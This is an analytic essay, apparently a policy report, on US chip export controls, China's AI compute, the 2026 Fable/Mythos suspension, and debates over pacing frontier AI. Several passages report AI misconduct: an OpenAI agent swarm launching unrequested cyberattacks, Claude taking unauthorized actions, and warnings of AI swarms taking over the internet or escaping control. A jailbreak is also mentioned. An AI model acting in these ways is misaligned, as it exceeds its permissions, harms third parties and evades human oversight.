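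Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, shows how hard it is to replace the missing chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines its site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated that they could hold enough Huawei chips to equal 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top figure is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. The site is growing quickly, up from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects only 141,000 by early 2028.

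Andreessen predicted in 2023 that if China couldn't buy from Nvidia, somebody else would sell to it. So far nobody has come close to replacing Nvidia. Huawei's best chip has about half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The controls keep Huawei's manufacturing partner from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Huawei's current output is 4% of Nvidia's, and even that depends partly on foreign components it stockpiled or smuggled, so some of China's "domestic" chips contain black-market parts. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese memory alone.

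The controls explain only part of the gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls. The Chinese government also turned away H20s that Washington was willing to sell. But the memory shortage and the missing machines are direct effects of the controls, and the $18 billion spent on H20s shows that Chinese companies wanted far more Nvidia chips than they could get.

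Huawei is nonetheless becoming a usable substitute. According to Epoch AI, Huawei designed one version of its newest chip, the Ascend 950, for reading the prompt, which is the first stage of answering a user. Answering users demands less of the hardware than training a frontier model, but every Huawei chip that does it frees an Nvidia chip for training. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, plans to install at least 160,000 of another version, the 950DT, at one site. Those chips would roughly match Horinger in computing power, and they are about half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The controls probably helped Huawei by giving it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

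### Renting chips and copying models

Instead of smuggling chips, Chinese companies could rent them in other countries, which was generally legal as long as the chips' owner wasn't Chinese. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total, including rented chips, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

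Renting chips weakens the case that the controls worked, but it isn't evidence of a black market, because the government had restricted where chips could go and not who could use them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that officials were studying this gap in August 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong new model, Kimi K3. The November rule was meant to close the gap. Within weeks, according to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia had reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. A Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

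Distillation is another way around the controls. A developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which saves much of the work of learning how to produce good answers. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

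Outsiders can't tell how much of China's progress comes from copying other people's models, because they can't see the training data. If most of it does, chip controls alone can't preserve a lead, because a country short of chips can still copy much of what others used their chips to produce.

### Does enforcement need a police state?

Andreessen imagined that a government enforcing an AI ban would have to monitor every computer and seize people's GPUs. Four years of chip controls have required neither. Officials rely mainly on licences, customs records, company audits and prosecutions. Because a few companies supply nearly all the chips, one new rule can stop shipments to several countries.

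Many of the leaks could also have been detected from paperwork and simple arithmetic. In most of the cases that Grunewald describes, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for. One firm in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in a country with only a few hundred. But the controls let several hundred thousand chips through, so a ban that had to prevent nearly all leaks would need closer supervision.

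The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in July 2026 that such supervision could still be fairly ordinary, comparing it to the rules for addictive medicines. He was defending Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to limit AI development together. Under Plan A, anyone who buys AI chips would register with the government and need permission to resell them. Data centres would publish the size of their training runs and prove which code they were running. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely.

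Alexander expects this to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year. He guesses that chipmaking would go from being about as heavily regulated as the average American industry to being more heavily regulated than about 95% of them. He admits that the medicine rules are a nuisance, with endless forms and occasional "crippling shortages", but they haven't turned the country into a surveillance state. He adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to check the identities and physical security of their customers and their customers' customers, and hardly anyone complained.

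Critics can reply that people might train AI on ordinary computers, and stopping that would indeed require the police to look inside homes. Alexander answers that an H100 costs about $40,000 and that home computers work together very poorly. The largest training run spread across many locations has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. If consumer hardware roughly doubled from its present level, which at current rates would happen in the mid-2030s, governments might have to tax it or have manufacturers redesign it so that it couldn't train AI.

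Better training methods are a bigger problem for Plan A than more laptops, because they reduce the number of hidden chips a forbidden model would need. Plan A would also make companies publish their research, so anyone with hidden chips would learn the new methods.

Dual use also weakens the comparison with medicines. A pharmacist can check a pill count against prescriptions, but counting chips doesn't show what they are computing, so Plan A calls for operators to prove what code they run.

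From the New World objects that a state that demands to know everything about an industry will end up wanting to control it. The history of the chip controls partly supports this, since they began with exports to China and now extend to who rents computing time in other countries. But the burden has fallen on companies, and in November the government gave up its planned controls on trained models. The newsletter considers a neutral cap on hardware the best compromise in theory, but doubts that lobbyists would let it stay neutral. Alexander concedes that Plan A would take away one real freedom by banning the training of new open-weight models after 2030. Enforcing the ban would require supervising the few companies able to train them, but not searching anyone's computer for old ones.

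### Restricting a rival and restricting one's own companies

The smuggling figures probably overstate how much people would evade a domestic ban. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so buyers have little to fear from the local police once the chips cross the border. Under a domestic ban, an illegal data centre in Texas would need electricity, staff and a building while the US government was looking for it.

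But chip controls are also easier to sustain politically than a domestic ban would be. They cost American companies some foreign sales but let them train whatever they like at home. A ban would stop the work of some of the country's richest companies, which could lobby against it, and would deprive voters of products they want. Prohibition weakened when communities lost the will to enforce it, and the record of the chip controls doesn't show how long Americans would tolerate restrictions on themselves.

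## Restricting and slowing American AI in 2026: does it hand China the lead?

In 2026 the US government briefly took two frontier models off the market, and frontier AI companies began asking to slow down. Nobody banned frontier training or paused all of it, so these events can't show whether a ban would give China the lead, but they do provide some of the numbers needed for an estimate.

### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

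On Friday 12 June Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two newest models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Its older models stayed available.

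Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the models had launched only three days earlier. According to the think tank CFR, the Commerce Department issued the order, citing national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen the technique demonstrated and said it revealed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It called the order disproportionate.

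Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos for trusted cyber defenders while Fable stayed off, according to *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026). *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026) reported that general access returned on 1 July, so it had been off for 19 days.

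Customers may have turned to Chinese models in the meantime, but Anthropic's older models and its American rivals' models were still on sale. The order also restricted who could use the models, not what Anthropic could train, so it threatened the company's sales more than America's technical lead.

The episode does bear on whether a government can enforce a ban. One letter was enough to take a frontier model off the market, because customers reached it through Anthropic's servers. But an accelerationist can point out that a foreign business that lost its AI model on a Friday evening has a new reason to prefer an open-weight model, which no government can switch off, and many of the best of those are Chinese.

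### The call to "pace the frontier"

Anthropic had suggested a slowdown of its own earlier that month. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes the proposal, a "global coordination mechanism" loosely modelled on nuclear arms control, in which the leading labs would have to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, told the magazine he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down.

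In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed the objections that followed: regulatory capture, virtue signalling, naivety about China, and the oddity of companies asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

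OpenAI paused training for two weeks after a swarm of its AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Anthropic also paused some training after Claude took unauthorized actions, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Neither company was stopping altogether, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

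Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up that argument on 12 September. He wanted to slow down because AI was now helping to build the next generation of AI, which made progress much faster, and because he feared that a more capable version of OpenAI's swarm could take over much of the internet within 6–12 months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree to limit the speed of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Training would continue, but with enough time between advances to make the models safe. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he argues that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

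Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that by that night the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's xAI and Google DeepMind (Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis) had publicly agreed. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, had publicly opposed slowing two days before the essay appeared, and Parekh sides with him. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, had been attacking Amodei since August for wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

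On 30 November Amodei announced a small, unilateral slowdown at Anthropic. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, and was not responding to an incident. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to help develop more capable ones.

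The accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls for legislation to make parts of this compulsory. It also describes stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei agrees with Andreessen on that point.

### Are the chief executives bootleggers?

In 2023, Andreessen charged that AI executives want regulation to protect them from competitors. That charge fits the events of September better than those of 2023. Karpf, who is not an accelerationist, noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was beating OpenAI, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was about to sell shares to the public. The leading company benefits if all the competitors agree to keep their current positions. Karpf accepts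 that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and wants regulation, but thinks Amodei should have less power over the industry.

The fact that Altman and Musk agree is evidence both for and against the companies acting out of self-interest. Companies that are behind have little reason to lock in the current ranking. But the biggest companies might all gain from a rule that kept out newcomers, and a cartel would also begin with them agreeing.

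Yandle's advice was to look at the details of a rule, and those mostly favour Amodei. An established firm seeking protection from competition would want a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei asks for nearly the opposite, according to the blogger Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to free a company from liability for harm. His proposed waiting period would apply to the most capable new models, so it would affect Anthropic before any startup. Mandatory audits are more open to suspicion, because they cost a small company proportionally more.

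The restrictions on China would hurt Anthropic's competitors more directly than any other part of the plan. Amodei wants the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from Chinese companies, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. By Yandle's standard, these restrictions are the most suspicious part of the plan. They are also the part that American politicians who want to beat China are most likely to support. Huang's dissent deserves the same scrutiny, since a slowdown in training could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

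### How much of the lead would a slowdown use up?

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's November essay, in which he wrote that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". The figure is an executive's judgement rather than a measurement. He gave it while explaining why a six-week pause was a real sacrifice, and a smaller lead makes that sacrifice look bigger. Because he wrote "rarely more than", the figure is also closer to a ceiling than an average. But companies now hold back some of their best models or release them first to selected partners, so comparing public models may understate the lead.

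Suppose the lead is 6–12 months, meaning that Chinese developers match an American model that long after it appears. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, the loss is roughly

months of lead lost = fraction by which progress slows × months the slowdown lasts

Safety rules that slowed American companies by 2% for two years would set them back about half a month (0.02 × 24 months). A complete national pause of six months would set them back up to six months, which is the whole American lead if that lead is six months and half of it if the lead is twelve.

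The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects of Amodei's proposals with a model of how AI speeds up AI research. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. He thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. Waiting periods would cause longer delays. If the 14-day wait applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60–90 days, which Amodei suggests for legislation, would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5–5 months. Lifland stresses that these numbers are very uncertain.

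The following table shows how the delays would change the American lead if every American company slowed equally and China didn't slow at all. For the waiting periods, it uses the delay to the automation of white-collar work, which is the longer one.

| Measure | Delay | What remains of a 6–12 month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delayed once by six weeks | 2–3 days | Nearly all of it |
| Safety rules that slow progress by 2% for two years | About half a month | 5.5–11.5 months |
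| 14-day waiting period | About 4 weeks | 5–11 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 3.5–5 months | 1–8.5 months |
| Six-month pause | Up to 6 months | 0–6 months |

The accelerationists' warning that restrictions would hand China the lead is badly exaggerated for ordinary safety rules but reasonable for a long national pause. The 60–90-day wait falls between the two, and Amodei supports it while also insisting that democracies stay ahead.

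A pause by one company costs the country less than a pause by all of them. If Anthropic stopped for six months, the United States would still have OpenAI and Google, and by Amodei's account the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The national lead could shrink only to what the next American company holds. (Anthropic would lose a good deal more, which is one reason to expect few volunteers.)

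The table probably overstates the loss in one respect. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because the American models available would be less capable. Distillation is one way this could happen. The effect wouldn't be immediate, since Chinese companies could keep learning from existing models. But copying would at most let them catch up. To pull ahead, they would have to train better models than anyone else had, with a fraction of America's compute.

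If AI is accelerating AI research, six months in 2027 could bring more progress than all of 2025, and falling six months behind would leave a country much further behind in ability than the same lag would today. That would make an American pause riskier, but it would also make those six months more valuable for safety work, so it doesn't settle the argument.

Andreessen, who believes that followers catch up easily, would also need to show that something decisive happens during the few months when America is ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, presses Amodei on the same point. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in a frontier model turns into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. He calls Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted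 than demonstrated".

### Would China race on regardless?

The calculation above assumes that China won't slow down, whatever America does. Beijing's first response to Amodei's September essay seemed to confirm that assumption. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America wants "technological hegemony in AI". The state-run Global Times also published criticism of the essay from three Chinese researchers.

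But their objections were mainly to the export controls. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained that Amodei admits pacing AI would eventually require China's cooperation, yet tries to cut off its chips and openly seeks a bigger American lead. Beijing was unlikely to welcome an offer on those terms, so its refusal doesn't show how it would answer a proposal for both countries to slow down equally.

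But other signs suggest that China takes AI risks seriously. Its economic planning agency said in November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. That month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The US and China have also taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

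These signs don't amount to a commitment to slow down. Safety standards can coexist with rapid development, as they do in aviation, and an essay in a party journal isn't a policy. Still, the Qiushi essay makes it hard to argue that Chinese leaders have never heard of the danger or would regard any talk of it as an American trick.

In a post on X on 6 December, Amodei put the chance of China joining a global pause at "very low", adding "but we should try", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thinks it more likely that both sides will slow down without a treaty. Democracies would adopt safety rules and restrict China's access to chips, and China would limit its own AI because powerful AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power.

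### Who should stop first?

*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei supports a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. That condition answers the accelerationists' argument about China, because nobody gives up a lead if everybody stops. It also means the pause can't start until somebody persuades Beijing to join and works out how to check compliance.

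Scott Alexander, who defended Plan A, objects to stopping alone for a different reason. In autumn 2026 he wrote against a strategy he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Its supporters want people who think their company is building something catastrophic to stop at once and warn the public, whatever other companies do. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his first choice as a mutual pause that includes governments and his second as a pause among the companies that take safety most seriously.

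His fallback, Plan C, is closer to racing. The more careful companies would build up as large a lead as they could, stop together just before AI became seriously dangerous, and spend the lead on making one system safe. They would release it at the last moment before less careful rivals caught up. The economics blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, supports Alexander on the grounds that safety work costs time and money, which only a company with a lead can afford. (An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored his post.)

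Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answers in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts to the same thing as the nationalist case for racing. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate so that the bad guys don't get there first. If every company and country reasoned that way, they would all race. Alexander replies that he prefers a bargain too, and accepts that the careful companies might fail to reach one.

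The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander chose the weakest kind of unilateral pause to argue against. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a more limited kind, in which one company stops frontier training on its own terms, moves its researchers to alignment and products instead of firing them, and starts again if nobody follows. The company loses at most the time it spends waiting. Alexander's alternative, in which companies promise to pause if others do, isn't necessarily easier to arrange, though it sounds safer. Each company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether the others had really stopped, and Irving doubts that companies tend to act on such evidence.

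Lifland would apply a similar idea to a country. He argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, the United States should resume, but go as slowly as it can without losing. A pause of a month or two for talks would preserve most of the American lead.

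America's short lead is also a problem for Amodei. He wants an extra year or two for safety research, but he estimates that America is rarely more than 6–12 months ahead. America couldn't take that much time and keep its lead unless China slowed down too, whether by agreement, for its own reasons or for lack of chips. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, which makes an international agreement even harder to avoid.
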